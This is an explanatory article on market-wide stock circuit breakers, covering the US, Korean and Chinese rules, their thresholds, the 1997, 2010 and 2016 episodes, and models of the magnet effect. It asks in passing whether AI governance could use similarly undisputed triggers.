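# Stock market circuit breakers as automatic triggers that are rarely disputed, and whether AI could have one

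## What a market-wide circuit breaker is and how it halts trading

A market-wide circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading in all shares on a stock market when a stock index falls by a preset percentage. The name comes from the electrical switch that cuts a circuit when the current becomes dangerous. American exchanges adopted the first such rules in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and exchanges in China, South Korea and elsewhere later wrote their own. The halts, most of which are short, are meant to give investors and exchanges time to assess the situation during a severe fall, before buyers become so scarce that trading breaks down.

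A circuit breaker is an example of a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that sets off a fixed response when met, without a new decision. Every trigger needs a metric, the quantity to measure, and a threshold, the value that sets off the response. In the United States, the metric is the S&P 500 index, and the first threshold is a 7% fall from the previous day's close. When the US breaker has fired, hardly anybody has disputed that the index fell that far. A trigger that is rarely disputed would be useful in other fields too, including AI governance, where a pause or an inspection might follow if a metric crossed a threshold. Whether such a trigger is possible there depends on why the circuit breaker is so rarely disputed.

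### What a stock index measures

A share is a part-ownership of a company, and its price is whatever a buyer last paid for it. An index condenses the prices of many shares into one number. S&P Dow Jones Indices, the private company that publishes the S&P 500, takes about 500 large American companies, multiplies each one's share price (p) by the number of its shares open to public trading (q), adds up the results and divides the total by a scaling number (D):

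index = (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ) / D

The scaling number has no economic meaning. The company adjusts it when one firm replaces another on the list, so that the replacement itself does not move the index. Investors care about the percentage change in the index, which weights each firm by its market value. If a firm that makes up 5% of the index loses a tenth of its value while the others do not change, the index falls by 0.5%. If the same firm became worthless overnight, the index would fall by 5%, which is not enough to trigger a halt.

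A 7% fall in the S&P 500 in one day requires heavy losses across much of the index, which happens when something hits most companies at once, such as a pandemic or a banking panic. The largest firms can move the index somewhat by themselves, and it leaves out thousands of small companies. Even so, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of American stock markets, called it "the best reference for gauging a decline in the markets overall" in an order printed in the Federal Register (2022).

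### The present American rule

A circuit breaker tracks how far an index, called its reference value, has fallen from its previous close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out the American rule's three levels for traders on the New York Stock Exchange. The table applies these levels to a day after the index closed at 7,000.

| Level | Fall from previous close | Index value | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
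|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6,510 | Halt of at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 2 | 13% | 6,090 | Halt of at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 3 | 20% | 5,600 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The round number is near current prices. The S&P 500 closed at 7,404.20 on 1 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), so the next day's trigger levels were about 6,886, 6,442 and 5,923.

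Suppose the index closed at 7,000 on Monday and falls to 6,510 at 10:00 on Tuesday morning. Trading stops until at least 10:15. After the market reopens, the index climbs to 6,600 and then drops through 6,510 again. Trading continues this time, because Level 1 can halt it only once a day. A new 7% fall from the reopening price doesn't count, because all three levels are measured from Monday's close. The next halt comes if the index reaches 6,090 before 3:25 p.m.; after that, trading continues at this level. If the index reaches 5,600 at any time on Tuesday, the market closes until Wednesday.

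The afternoon cut-off exists because the SEC wanted the 4:00 p.m. closing auction on American exchanges to be orderly even in a falling market. A halt that began at 3:24 would last until 3:39 at the earliest, and NYSE holds no reopening auctions after 3:50. A stock that has not reopened by then does not trade until the closing auction.

The rule gives exchanges no discretion over the halt. Under the New York exchange's version, which the blog BrokeAndBroker reproduces with its old number, 80B, the exchange "shall halt trading in all stocks". Regulators chose the percentages as a compromise after earlier thresholds proved too low and then too high.

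The breaker responds only to sudden falls because the count starts again every morning. A market that lost 3% a day for ten days would end about 26% lower without a halt. The breaker also works only in regular hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. Investors can still trade S&P 500 futures overnight. These are contracts on the later value of the index, and they have their own limit. According to the Miami station NBC 6, once they are down 7%, trading stops until somebody is willing to buy at the limit price.

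### From the index to the halted share

Halting trading in any particular share after a fall in the index involves several firms' computers. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the fullest account of how they work together. The American exchanges and advisers from large trading firms wrote it at the SEC's request.

Two central services, called securities information processors, each merge prices from all the American exchanges into one data feed. One covers shares with their main listing on Nasdaq, and the other, the Consolidated Tape processor, covers the rest. At 7:00 a.m. and again at 8:00, the Consolidated Tape processor calculates the three circuit breaker levels from the S&P 500's value at 4:00 p.m. on the previous trading day and sends them to subscribers. After a close of 7,000, for example, everyone in the market can know well before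 regular trading starts that the levels are 6,510, 6,090 and 5,600.

From 9:30, S&P Dow Jones Indices publishes a new value of the index every second. Its data centres in New Jersey, Chicago and London each calculate the value separately. Cboe, an exchange operator, relays the result to the Consolidated Tape processor, which compares it with the day's trigger levels. The first time a value is 7% down, the processor sends a "Breach Level 1" message to its subscribers and to the Nasdaq processor, which passes it on.

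That message does not stop any trades by itself. Each share has a primary listing exchange, usually the New York exchange or Nasdaq, although it may trade on many others. Each listing exchange then sends a separate halt message for every security on its list, which makes more than 9,000 securities in all. Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the message for a Nasdaq share carries the code H, for halted, and a reason code that gives the level of the breach, so that a trading firm's software can distinguish a market-wide halt from a halt in one company. Markets in share options, which are rights to buy or sell a share at a set price, also stop. The New York exchange's options markets cancel any trade made after the halt begins.

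One step was still manual when the Working Group reported. CME, the Chicago exchange where S&P 500 futures trade, did not take the processors' feeds, so its staff heard of the breach on a conference call and halted the affected contracts by hand, which took about a minute. The breach had already triggered the halt, so the call was not for debating whether to have one.

Resuming trading does involve judgment. After 15 minutes, the listing exchanges reopen each share by auction, collecting orders and looking for the single price at which the most shares can trade. Nasdaq first sets limits 5% above and below the last sale, which are $95 and $105 for a share that last sold at $100. If the auction price would be $92, Nasdaq waits five more minutes and lowers the bottom limit to $90 but keeps the top one at $105. It also waits if orders to trade at any price remain unmatched. On the New York exchange,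 the auctions are run by designated market makers, firms with a duty to keep trading orderly in particular shares, and they can run them by hand when conditions require it. Shares therefore resume trading one at a time, some after more than 15 minutes, and the other exchanges wait for the listing exchange to reopen a share before they trade it.

### Price bands and sidecars

The market-wide breaker is easy to confuse with Limit Up-Limit Down, a system of price bands that American exchanges apply to single stocks. NYSE describes it as preventing trades in a security outside a range that updates continuously through the day. A NYSE fact sheet (2015) gave the range as 5% either side of a reference price for large companies' shares priced above $3, during the main part of the session. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes while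 the rest of the market continues. The bands limit sudden rises as well as falls. Because they move with the price, a share that slides slowly can lose far more than 5% in a day without a pause, whereas the market-wide breaker's three levels stay fixed all day.

The South Korean "sidecar" is broader than a single-stock pause but narrower than a full halt. It suspends program trading, in which investors trade whole baskets of shares at once, usually by computer, while other trading continues. For KOSDAQ, the country's market for smaller and technology companies, the Korea Exchange counts any simultaneous trade by one person in ten or more of the index's stocks as program trading. It also counts all index arbitrage, which exploits gaps between the price of a futures contract and the prices of the underlying shares. After five minutes, the suspended orders return to the market in the sequence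 the exchange accepted them.

On the main Korean market, whose index is the KOSPI, a sidecar fires when futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of 200 leading shares, fall by 5% or more for at least one minute. One fired at 11:33 a.m. on 23 November 2026, for the second session in a row, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Sidecars also fire on rises, unlike the American breaker. The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026) describes one that fired at 9:53 a.m. on 28 October. The KOSPI itself was up only 4.54% two minutes later, but the sidecar depends on the futures price, which had met the condition.

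South Korea also has a full circuit breaker, with thresholds of 8%, 15% and 20%. The fall must last for one minute before all products stop trading, according to Korea Exchange's *Circuit Breakers in stock market*. A sidecar and a circuit breaker can trigger on the same day. On 9 March 2026, the KOSPI had a sidecar and then a 20-minute halt of the whole market, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Circuit Breaker Halts KOSPI Trading for 20 Minutes Amid Plunge*.

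### What people can dispute about a halt

Three traders might object for different reasons to a halt triggered when the index touches 6,510, a fall of 7%. The first disputes the reading. She denies that the index really reached the threshold, perhaps because a faulty price got into the calculation or the processor started from the wrong closing value. The second disputes the threshold. He accepts the figure but thinks 7% is too small a fall to justify stopping the whole market. The third disputes the response. She would object at any percentage because she doubts that a halt does any good, since she expects the frightened sellers to still be there when trading resumes.

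Regulators and exchanges have argued about the threshold for as long as the American rule has existed. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC wanted to raise Level 1 from 7% to 10%. It cited evidence from China that selling had intensified as prices neared a halt. This is known as the magnet effect, in which traders hurry to act before trading stops and so bring the halt closer. The MWCB Working Group looked for the same pattern in the American halts of March 2020, did not find it, and kept 7%.

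Whether halting trading calms the market is also unsettled. The Working Group concluded that those halts appeared to have done so. In its March 2022 Federal Register order making the rule permanent, the SEC judged the same figures inconclusive, partly because American share prices normally swing most at the start of the day and then settle down, whether or not trading is halted. It concluded only that the halts had done no apparent harm. Under the order, the exchanges must analyse any new halt within six months and consider whether the rule needs changing whenever the market drops by more than 5%.

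Neither side in these discussions doubted that the S&P 500 had fallen by 7%. The Working Group timed each crossing of that threshold to the second, and the SEC accepted that they had happened. The SEC received no public comments on the proposal, although this is weak evidence of agreement because the filing was technical.

People often dispute a circuit breaker's threshold and response, but rarely the reading that triggers it. This is odd, because a halt can hurt traders. It keeps people from selling when they want to, and it can void option trades that somebody was glad to have made. A trader who loses money this way has more reason to attack the reading than anything else about the halt. A successful complaint about the threshold or the response would change the rule only for the next crash, while a false reading would give him a grievance about his own losses that day.

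## The United States from 1987 to 2012: thresholds set too low, then too high

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 508 points, or 22.6%, to 1,738. The Dow, an older and simpler index than the S&P 500, is the sum of the share prices of 30 large American companies divided by a scaling number. A company with a $100 share therefore counts twice as much as one with a $50 share, even if the second company is far bigger. American exchanges used the Dow in every version of their circuit breaker until 2012.

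The exchanges had no circuit breakers that Monday, so no rule could stop trading. On Tuesday, 20 October, trading stopped anyway, but in a disorderly way. According to a short history of the crash in the SEC staff study *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), by midday trading had stopped in many individual stocks, and several options and futures exchanges had suspended business without coordinating with each other. The Chicago Fed's newsletter *Circuit Breakers* (1998) reports that two Chicago exchanges closed their index contracts because more than a fifth of the underlying stocks were not trading, although the New York exchange was officially open. The system that moves money between banks also had delays, and rumours spread that some clearinghouses, the firms that guarantee payment between buyers and sellers, had failed. Prices then recovered, and the Dow closed up 6% on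 the day.

A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady, an investment banker who later became Treasury Secretary, reported on the crash in January 1988. It argued for circuit breakers partly because trading had stopped anyway. A large enough fall halts trading without any planned trigger, because exchanges can process only so many orders and buyers can run out. These halts come at different times in different markets, which is dangerous because shares, options and index futures are in effect one market. A trader who holds offsetting positions in two of them may suddenly be able to trade in only one. The task force wanted exchanges to plan coordinated halts in advance and not wait for "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

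This argument supports a halt only when a fall is severe enough to threaten a breakdown. In a smaller fall, there is no unplanned halt for a planned one to replace, so the planned halt merely keeps people from trading. Most of the criticism of the American rule over the next ten years was based on this point.

### How a threshold fixed in points drifted

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposed the first thresholds in May 1988. All American markets in shares, options and index futures would stop for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points from its previous close, and for two hours if it fell 400. The exchanges adopted these thresholds in October. The Working Group (1998) later calculated that they had equalled falls of 12% and 19% at the time.

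A fixed number of points is a smaller percentage of a higher index:

fall needed (%) = 100 × points ÷ previous close

When the Dow was at about 2,083, a 250-point fall was 12%. By July 1996, the Dow had risen to around 5,550, so 250 points was 4.5% and 400 points was about 7%. The thresholds had not changed, but the rule had become more than two and a half times as sensitive. Thresholds on the computing power used to train AI models drift in a similar way.

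Because of this drift, a smaller fall could stop trading when a larger one had not. On 13 October 1989, the Dow lost 191 points, according to *Assessment of SEC and CFTC Studies*, a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Trading continued after that 6.91% fall because the 250-point threshold was then equal to a fall of about 9%. Eight years later, a fall of 4.54% stopped the whole market.

The committee had foreseen the problem, and its 1988 proposal included a quarterly review to keep the thresholds near 12% and 20%, but the exchanges left them unchanged for eight years. In July 1996 the SEC and CFTC approved shorter halts, of 30 minutes and one hour, and urged the exchanges to raise the thresholds. The SEC repeated the request that autumn, asking for halts only during declines of "historic proportions". By then a 4.1% fall was enough to trigger the first halt, though neither halt had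 ever occurred, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. In early 1997 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points. Because these were still set in points, their percentage equivalents would also drift as the market moved.

The threshold for a lesser New York exchange rule drifted further from its original level. The rule, called the "collar", restricted index arbitrage whenever the Dow moved 50 points in either direction. In 1988, 50 points was about 2.5% of the index. The exchange's original proposal allowed it to adjust the figure to maintain that percentage, but it never did, and by early 1998 a move of about 0.6% was enough. The collar was triggered nine times in 1993 and about 310 times in 1997, an average of more than once per trading day.

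The exchange also had a sidecar, a forerunner of the Korean one, which held back program trades for five minutes when S&P 500 futures fell 12 points. It fired 37 times in 1997. The pause was meant to let exchange staff find stocks with too many sellers and halt them, but the President's Working Group on Financial Markets reported that the delayed orders had never been lopsided enough to justify halting any stock.

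### The two halts of 27 October 1997

A currency crisis in Asia had been pulling down share prices abroad for months before it seriously affected New York. On Monday 27 October 1997, Hong Kong's main index fell 5.8%, and American shares opened lower. The Dow had closed on Friday at 7,715.41, so trading would halt if it fell to 7,365.41 and again at 7,165.41.

At 1:59 p.m. the Dow was down 343.56 points, just short of the first threshold of 350 points, which was 4.54% of Friday's close. Trading continued, and by 2:10 the index had regained about 70 points. It then fell again, and at 2:36, when it was down 354.36 points, trading in shares, options and index futures stopped for 30 minutes.

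Trading resumed at 3:06. By 3:10, more than four-fifths of the S&P 500 stocks on the New York exchange had reopened. S&P 500 futures then dropped 15 points in eight minutes, and share prices followed. At 3:30 the Dow crossed the second threshold. The rule required an hour's halt, but only half an hour of trading remained, so the market closed for the day. After the last trades were counted, the Dow was down 554.26 points, or 7.18%. The next morning it fell another 2.6%, began to recover soon after 10:00 and closed 4.7% higher.

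The SEC's staff interviewed traders at the twelve most active brokerage firms and the three most active mutual fund groups. Every firm thought the first threshold was too low. The staff agreed and found that the Dow had fallen by as much on 11 earlier days since 1945. They also found few signs of the danger the Brady task force had in mind. Buyers were still in the market, firms had no shortage of cash, and most traders spent the 30 minutes waiting for the market to reopen.

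All the traders also objected to the early close. One firm lost an estimated $1 million or more because it could not close out an options position in time. Others pointed out that losses could have been severe if the halt had come on a day when many options expired. Some blamed the early close for the next day's falls abroad, which reached about 14% in Hong Kong. The staff thought it might have contributed, but foreign markets had also fallen sharply after earlier American declines that involved no halt.

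Many traders went further and called any such interference with trading counterproductive. Officials responsible for risk management and small investors' accounts were more likely to welcome a "timeout", provided the thresholds were high. The evidence could not settle the disagreement. Prices fell faster after the first halt than before it, perhaps because traders expected the second (a magnet effect), but the SEC's staff would not draw a firm conclusion from one afternoon.

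The SEC's staff recorded no complaint that the Dow had not really fallen 350 points, although a few firms could have made one because they had received late price data before the first halt. That evening, CNNfn's *Dow's drop sparks curbs* (1997) gave the fall at the first halt as 354.37 points. The SEC's staff spent months reconstructing the day from trading records and reached nearly the same figure, 354.36.

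### The change to percentages in 1998

In April 1998, the SEC and CFTC approved thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. The New York exchange converted these percentages into points at the start of each quarter, using the Dow's average close in the previous month. This removed most of the drift between points and percentages, but some remained within each quarter. For example, if the Dow averaged 10,000 in March, the first threshold from April to June would be 1,000 points. If the index then rose to 11,000 by June, a 1,000-point fall would be 9.1%.

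The new rule also made it harder for a halt to end the trading day early. After 2:30 p.m., a 10% fall no longer stopped trading. Closing prices matter to many people who do not trade that day, such as investors selling out of a mutual fund, who receive its value at the end of the day. If a halt fixed that value before prices had finished falling, they could cash out at too high a price. The fund might then have to sell shares to pay them, pushing prices down further. The Chicago Fed gave this as one reason the exchange decided to let the Dow fall 30% before closing for the day.

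The futures exchange in Chicago instead allowed its S&P 500 contract to fall no more than 20% in a day. Suppose the market falls 30%, and a trader holds futures to offset his losses on options. The futures price can fall only 20%, so he must find cash to cover the missing 10% on a day when credit is scarce. The exchange set the lower limit to restrict the payments its members would have to make after a crash.

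The Chicago Fed's newsletter also questioned the metric. It favoured the S&P 500 as more representative than the 30 stocks of the Dow, and suggested another trigger, which would halt the market once a given share of stocks had stopped trading. This would measure strain on the exchanges more directly than a fall in prices does. The criticism concerns what the rule should measure, so it does not fit neatly under either the threshold or the response. It does not dispute the reading, since someone can prefer the S&P 500 and still accept that the Dow fell 350 points.

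### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Twelve years later, the thresholds were too high to halt trading during a sudden fall. On Thursday 6 May 2010, shares were already falling because investors feared that Greece would default on its debts. At about 2:32 p.m., an investment firm began selling E-mini futures, a popular contract on the S&P 500, to protect its shareholdings against further losses. It sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) put their value at over $4 billion.

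The firm used a computer program that each minute offered contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. If 100,000 contracts were traded in one minute, the program would offer 9,000 in the next. It therefore sold faster when other firms traded heavily, even if they were only passing the same contracts back and forth. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets then spread the fall from futures to shares.

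The CFTC and SEC staffs' *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published twelve days later, put the Dow's low that day at 9,872.57, between 2:45 and 2:47 p.m. That was about 995 points, or 9.2%, below the previous close of 10,868.00. By 2:50 the index was back at 10,232, and it ended the day down 3.2%. The Dow had not reached the 10% threshold, and even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m.

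A much smaller breaker did fire at 2:45:28, when the Chicago exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. This breaker fires when the next trades would set off a chain of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level, and push the price outside a preset range. The futures price rebounded after the pause. One rebound is weak evidence, but it suggests that a halt can be useful in a fall of less than 10%.

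The fall also shows how a dispute over the reading could arise. Procter & Gamble, one of the Dow's 30 companies, traded at $39.37 at 2:47:15, about 36% below its price at 2:40. Going by the regulators' table of prices, one share of each of the 30 companies cost about $1,384 in total at 2:40, so Procter & Gamble's fall of about $22 was enough to take 1.6% off the index on its own. At its lowest, the index was 0.8 percentage points short of a 10% fall. If the fall had come earlier in the day, one such price could have pushed the index over the threshold and caused a halt, and traders would have had good reason to ask whether the market had really fallen 10%. The same trade would have mattered less in an index of 500 companies weighted by size.

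### Cancelling trades by a cut-off chosen afterwards

Most shares fell roughly in line with the index, but a minority fell to absurd prices. Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds, then returned to its old price seconds later. These prices came from stub quotes, which are token offers that firms never expected anyone to accept. Firms that had to offer both to buy and to sell a share at all times often met the requirement with a stub quote to buy at a penny. When the real buyers withdrew, only the stub quotes remained, and automatic sell orders were filled at those prices.

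After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator, FINRA, agreed to cancel trades at prices more than 60% away from the share's price at 2:40 p.m., which undid over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. The exchanges already had rules for cancelling "clearly erroneous" trades, but nobody trading at 2:45 could have known what the cutoff would be. If a share was trading at $50 at 2:40, someone who then sold it for $19 would get it back, while someone who sold it for $21 would be left with a $29 loss.

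Far more of the trades at sharply lower prices stood than were cancelled. Between 2:40 and 3:00, the CFTC and SEC counted about 14,500 trades at least 60% below the 2:40 price. Another 87,000 were between 10% and 60% below it, and these stood, including the Procter & Gamble trade at $39.37. The trade magazine FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* remarked on how many sales at badly depressed prices had survived. The regulators' staffs wanted better rules for cancelling trades, to give investors "greater consistency, transparency and predictability".

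The futures exchange had decided beforehand that it would normally let any E-mini trade stand if the price was within six points of the market. On 6 May, nobody asked it to cancel an E-mini trade, and it cancelled none. The comparison is not quite fair to the stock exchanges, because the futures exchange had also paused trading before prices could become absurd, so its traders had less to complain about. Even so, it did not have to choose a cut-off after the losses were known, when any choice would favour some traders at the expense of others.

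Critics objected to where the exchanges set the 60% threshold and when they chose it. Their objections did not depend on any doubt about the prices. Anyone could look up a share's price at 2:40 and work out whether a later trade was 58% or 62% below it.

### The rule of 2012

The first rule change after the Flash Crash was a trial rule for single stocks. It stopped trading in any S&P 500 stock for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. The regulators' staffs also recommended reviewing the market-wide breaker, and on 31 May 2012 the SEC approved the present version. It replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, lowered the first threshold from 10% to 7% and shortened the halts. It also reset the thresholds every day, which removed the remaining drift.

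These changes would have reversed the outcome on both days. On 6 May 2010, the S&P 500 was down about 8.5% at its lowest point, well before the present afternoon cut-off of 3:25, so the new rule would have halted trading. On 27 October 1997, the S&P 500 was down only 6.87% when the market closed early, so the new rule would not have halted trading by then, although the Dow was down more than 7%.

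| Version | Index | Thresholds | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | Dow | 250 points (12%) | 1 hour |
| | | 400 points (19%) | 2 hours |
| July 1996 | Dow | 250 points (4.5%) | 30 minutes |
| | | 400 points (7%) | 1 hour |
| Early 1997 | Dow | 350 points (4.5% that October) | 30 minutes |
| | | 550 points (7.1% that October) | 1 hour |
| January 1998 (interim) | Dow | 350 points | 30 minutes; none from 3:00 p.m. |
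| | | 550 points | 1 hour; 30 minutes from 2:00 to 3:00 p.m.; rest of day from 3:00 |
| April 1998 | Dow | 10% | 1 hour before 2:00 p.m.; 30 minutes from 2:00 to 2:30; none later |
| | | 20% | 2 hours before 1:00 p.m.; 1 hour from 1:00 to 2:00; rest of day later |
| | | 30% | Rest of day |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7% | 15 minutes; none from 3:25 p.m. |
| | | 13% | 15 minutes; none from 3:25 p.m. |
| | | 20% | Rest of day |

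Regulators and exchanges repeatedly revised the thresholds and halt lengths in these 24 years, and changed the index once. They made these changes because halts had been triggered too easily, had closed the market too early or had not happened at all. They made none of them because a false figure had triggered a halt. This is limited evidence, because the breaker had been triggered on only one day, and few people have reason to check a reading that doesn't trigger a halt.

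When the exchanges reviewed the rule after the halts of March 2020, the MWCB Working Group considered lowering the first threshold to 5%, which would have matched the overnight limit on S&P 500 futures at the time. It decided against this because the industry had already used triggers that were too low in 1997.

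## China in January 2016: a circuit breaker withdrawn after four days

China's market-wide circuit breaker had a first threshold of 5%, a figure American exchanges later considered and rejected. It took effect on Monday 4 January, the first trading day of 2016. It ended trading for the day that afternoon and again on Thursday morning, and the exchanges suspended it on Thursday evening. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) called it the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets.

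### The rule and the warnings about it

The breaker was tied to the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% move from the previous close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Unlike with the American breaker, rises as well as falls could trigger it. The 5% halt could occur once a day in each direction, according to HKEX's *New Circuit Breaker to Apply to Stock Connect's Northbound Trading* (2015), a notice from the Hong Kong exchange to investors who trade Shanghai shares through it. Traders could enter and cancel orders during the halt, and an auction then reopened the market. From 2:45 p.m., 15 minutes before the normal close, a 5% move ended trading for the day.

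Regulators proposed the breaker after the crash of 2015, when shares driven up by borrowed money lost $5 trillion in value in a few months. The two stock exchanges and the financial futures exchange asked for comments that September and received 4,861. Their reply appears in Mondo Visione's *Shanghai Stock Exchange, Shenzhen Stock Exchange, China Financial Futures Exchange Issue Rules* (2015). The most common complaint was that a first halt of 30 minutes was too long, and the exchanges cut it to 15. Others warned that the thresholds were low, and so close together that the market might hit both in quick succession. They suggested a single threshold, thresholds of 6% and 8%, or a wider gap.

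The exchanges kept 5% and 7% for two reasons. First, China limits each share's daily move to 10%, so the index can't move more than 10% either. A breaker set at the American levels of 13% and 20% would never fire. This left little room for two thresholds, although 6% and 8% would have fitted. Second, the exchanges had checked their figures against 11 years of price data. But traders in those years had not known that the market would close after a 7% move, so the data could not show how they would behave once they knew.

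### Monday 4 January

Shares fell from the start on Monday. A survey had shown manufacturing shrinking for a fifth month, and a six-month ban on share sales by companies' largest shareholders was due to end that Friday. The CSI 300 was down about 4% for most of the morning, according to an analysis by the bank UBS, reprinted by the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes (2016).

The market reopened after lunch at 1:00 p.m. At 1:12 the index was down 5%, and trading stopped until 1:27, according to HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016). At 1:34 the fall reached 7%, and the market closed almost an hour and a half early. By then 1,318 shares had fallen by their 10% limit and only 41 were up on the day.

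Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes investors hurrying to sell between the two halts. The head of sales trading at a large Chinese broker said investors had "rushed to the door" because they feared a further fall, while a money manager in Shanghai said they feared being unable to sell once the breaker fired. Traders told Bloomberg that the halts had worked as expected, with no major technical problems.

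Before the market opened on Tuesday, Deng Ge, spokesman for the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), defended the rule. He said that the breaker had cooled the market somewhat on Monday and that investors needed time to adapt, according to Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016). Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and Nomura disagreed, saying that the halts had failed to restore calm because investors rushed to sell before the market closed, the Taipei Times (2016) reported. Analysts proposed a higher first threshold and a wider gap between the thresholds, as some of the comments in September had done.

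### Thursday 7 January and the withdrawal

On Thursday the CSI 300 opened 1.66% down, at 3,481.15, its high for the day. By 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the open, it was down 5%, and HKEX announced a halt until 9:57. HKEX next announced that the index had fallen 7% and that trading was halted from 9:58 for the rest of the day.

Trading did not stop as soon as the index crossed either threshold. According to the Shanghai exchange, as reported by Tang (2016) in the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao*, the last trades came at 9:43:02 before the first halt and 9:59:09 before the second, by which time the index was down 5.38% and 7.21%. Investors could trade for a total of about a quarter of an hour that day. The exchange said the halts were delayed because the index combines prices from two cities, which takes time to calculate and transmit, and because the trading systems then need time to shut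 down.

That evening the exchanges announced that they would suspend the rule from Friday. Deng denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but said, "The negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect" (Reuters, *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout*, 2016). In a fuller explanation, which Kankanews (2016) reported, he blamed the magnet effect for speeding up the fall.

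On Friday, without the breaker, the Shanghai Composite, a broader index of Shanghai shares, rose 1.97% (Li 2016). This is weak evidence that the breaker had been holding prices down, because the CSRC had also dealt with another cause of the selling. On Thursday it issued new limits on sales by large shareholders to replace the expiring ban. Large shareholders now had to announce sales through the exchange's ordinary auctions 15 trading days ahead, so no such sales could begin before February.

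### How a halt can bring itself nearer

The magnet effect can occur even when investors are calm and don't think shares are overpriced. Suppose a fund manager has to sell a large block of shares today to raise cash. If she sells gradually over two hours, her selling pushes the price down a little and costs her 50,000 yuan. Selling everything at once pushes the price down further and costs her 100,000 yuan, so on a normal day she sells gradually.

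Now suppose the market might close for the day after the first hour. She would have sold half the block, at a cost of 25,000 yuan, and would have to borrow the rest of the cash overnight for another 200,000. If p is the probability of a closure, her expected cost of selling gradually is:

50,000 × (1 − p) + 225,000 × p = 50,000 + 175,000p

This exceeds 100,000 yuan once p is above about 29%. She therefore sells gradually if she thinks a closure has a 10% chance, but sells everything immediately if she thinks it has a 50% chance. Her sale lowers the index, which makes a closure more likely, so a second manager who had put the chance at 25% and was willing to wait may now sell too.

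The 15-minute halt was supposed to interrupt this process. In China it probably made matters worse, because trading resumed so close to the level at which the market would close for the day. An index that has fallen 5% has to lose only another 2.1% of its current value to be down 7%. On Thursday the late trades had already taken the index down to 94.62% of its previous close, so a further fall of 1.7% was enough. Under the American rule, an index that reopens after a 7% fall has to lose another 14% of its value before the market closes for the day.

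Sellers also had 15 minutes to notice how close the 7% threshold was and to enter orders for the reopening. Buyers had little reason to take the other side, because China's "T+1" rule bars investors from selling shares on the day they buy them. Anyone who bought at 1:30 on Monday had to hold the shares overnight whether or not the market closed early.

### Two models of the magnet effect

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, set out the theory two decades before China's halts. In his model, traders choose when to trade and know that a halt is mandatory once the condition is met. Like the fund manager, they trade sooner than would otherwise be best for them, which can make prices swing more and worsen the movement that the breaker is supposed to contain. Subrahmanyam also considered a breaker that halts a main market and a smaller one together, as the Brady task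 force had recommended for shares and futures. Some traders then move from the main market to the smaller one, and prices swing less in the main market and more in the smaller one.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled the same problem in continuous trading. They compared two markets that differ only in whether they have a breaker. An earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) states the basic assumption that investors trade to share risk. An investor who bought shares with borrowed money, for example, may want to sell some after bad news. She can't sell during a halt, so she wants to sell some before it begins, and other investors will buy them only at a lower price.

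The price in this model is therefore generally lower with a breaker than without one, even on days when no halt occurs. As the market nears the threshold, volatility (the size of price swings) rises steeply, large falls become more likely than large rises, and the chance of a halt grows at an increasing rate. The strength of these effects depends on how tight the threshold is compared with the market's ordinary movements. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article by Vereckey from MIT's business school, reports Chen's view that China should have set its thresholds wider than the American ones, because news moves Chinese share prices more.

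*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) also models how investors' expectations of a halt feed back into the price. In the model, the mere existence of a halt level pulls the price toward it, but less strongly if the trigger depends on volatility instead of a fixed price.

By contrast, a circuit breaker reduced the fall in a simulation whose traders could not see a halt coming and so could not rush to sell before it. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) modelled a market for one share with 1,000 simulated traders and turned some of their orders into mistaken sales. From a fair value of 10,000, the price fell by an average of 2,054 when the limits were too wide to have any effect, and by 315 with one of the tighter breakers. The halt worked because the mistakes stopped after a while, and fewer of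 them reached the market if trading was closed in the meantime. A breaker's value thus depends on what is causing the fall and on whether traders can see the halt coming.

### Evidence from whole markets

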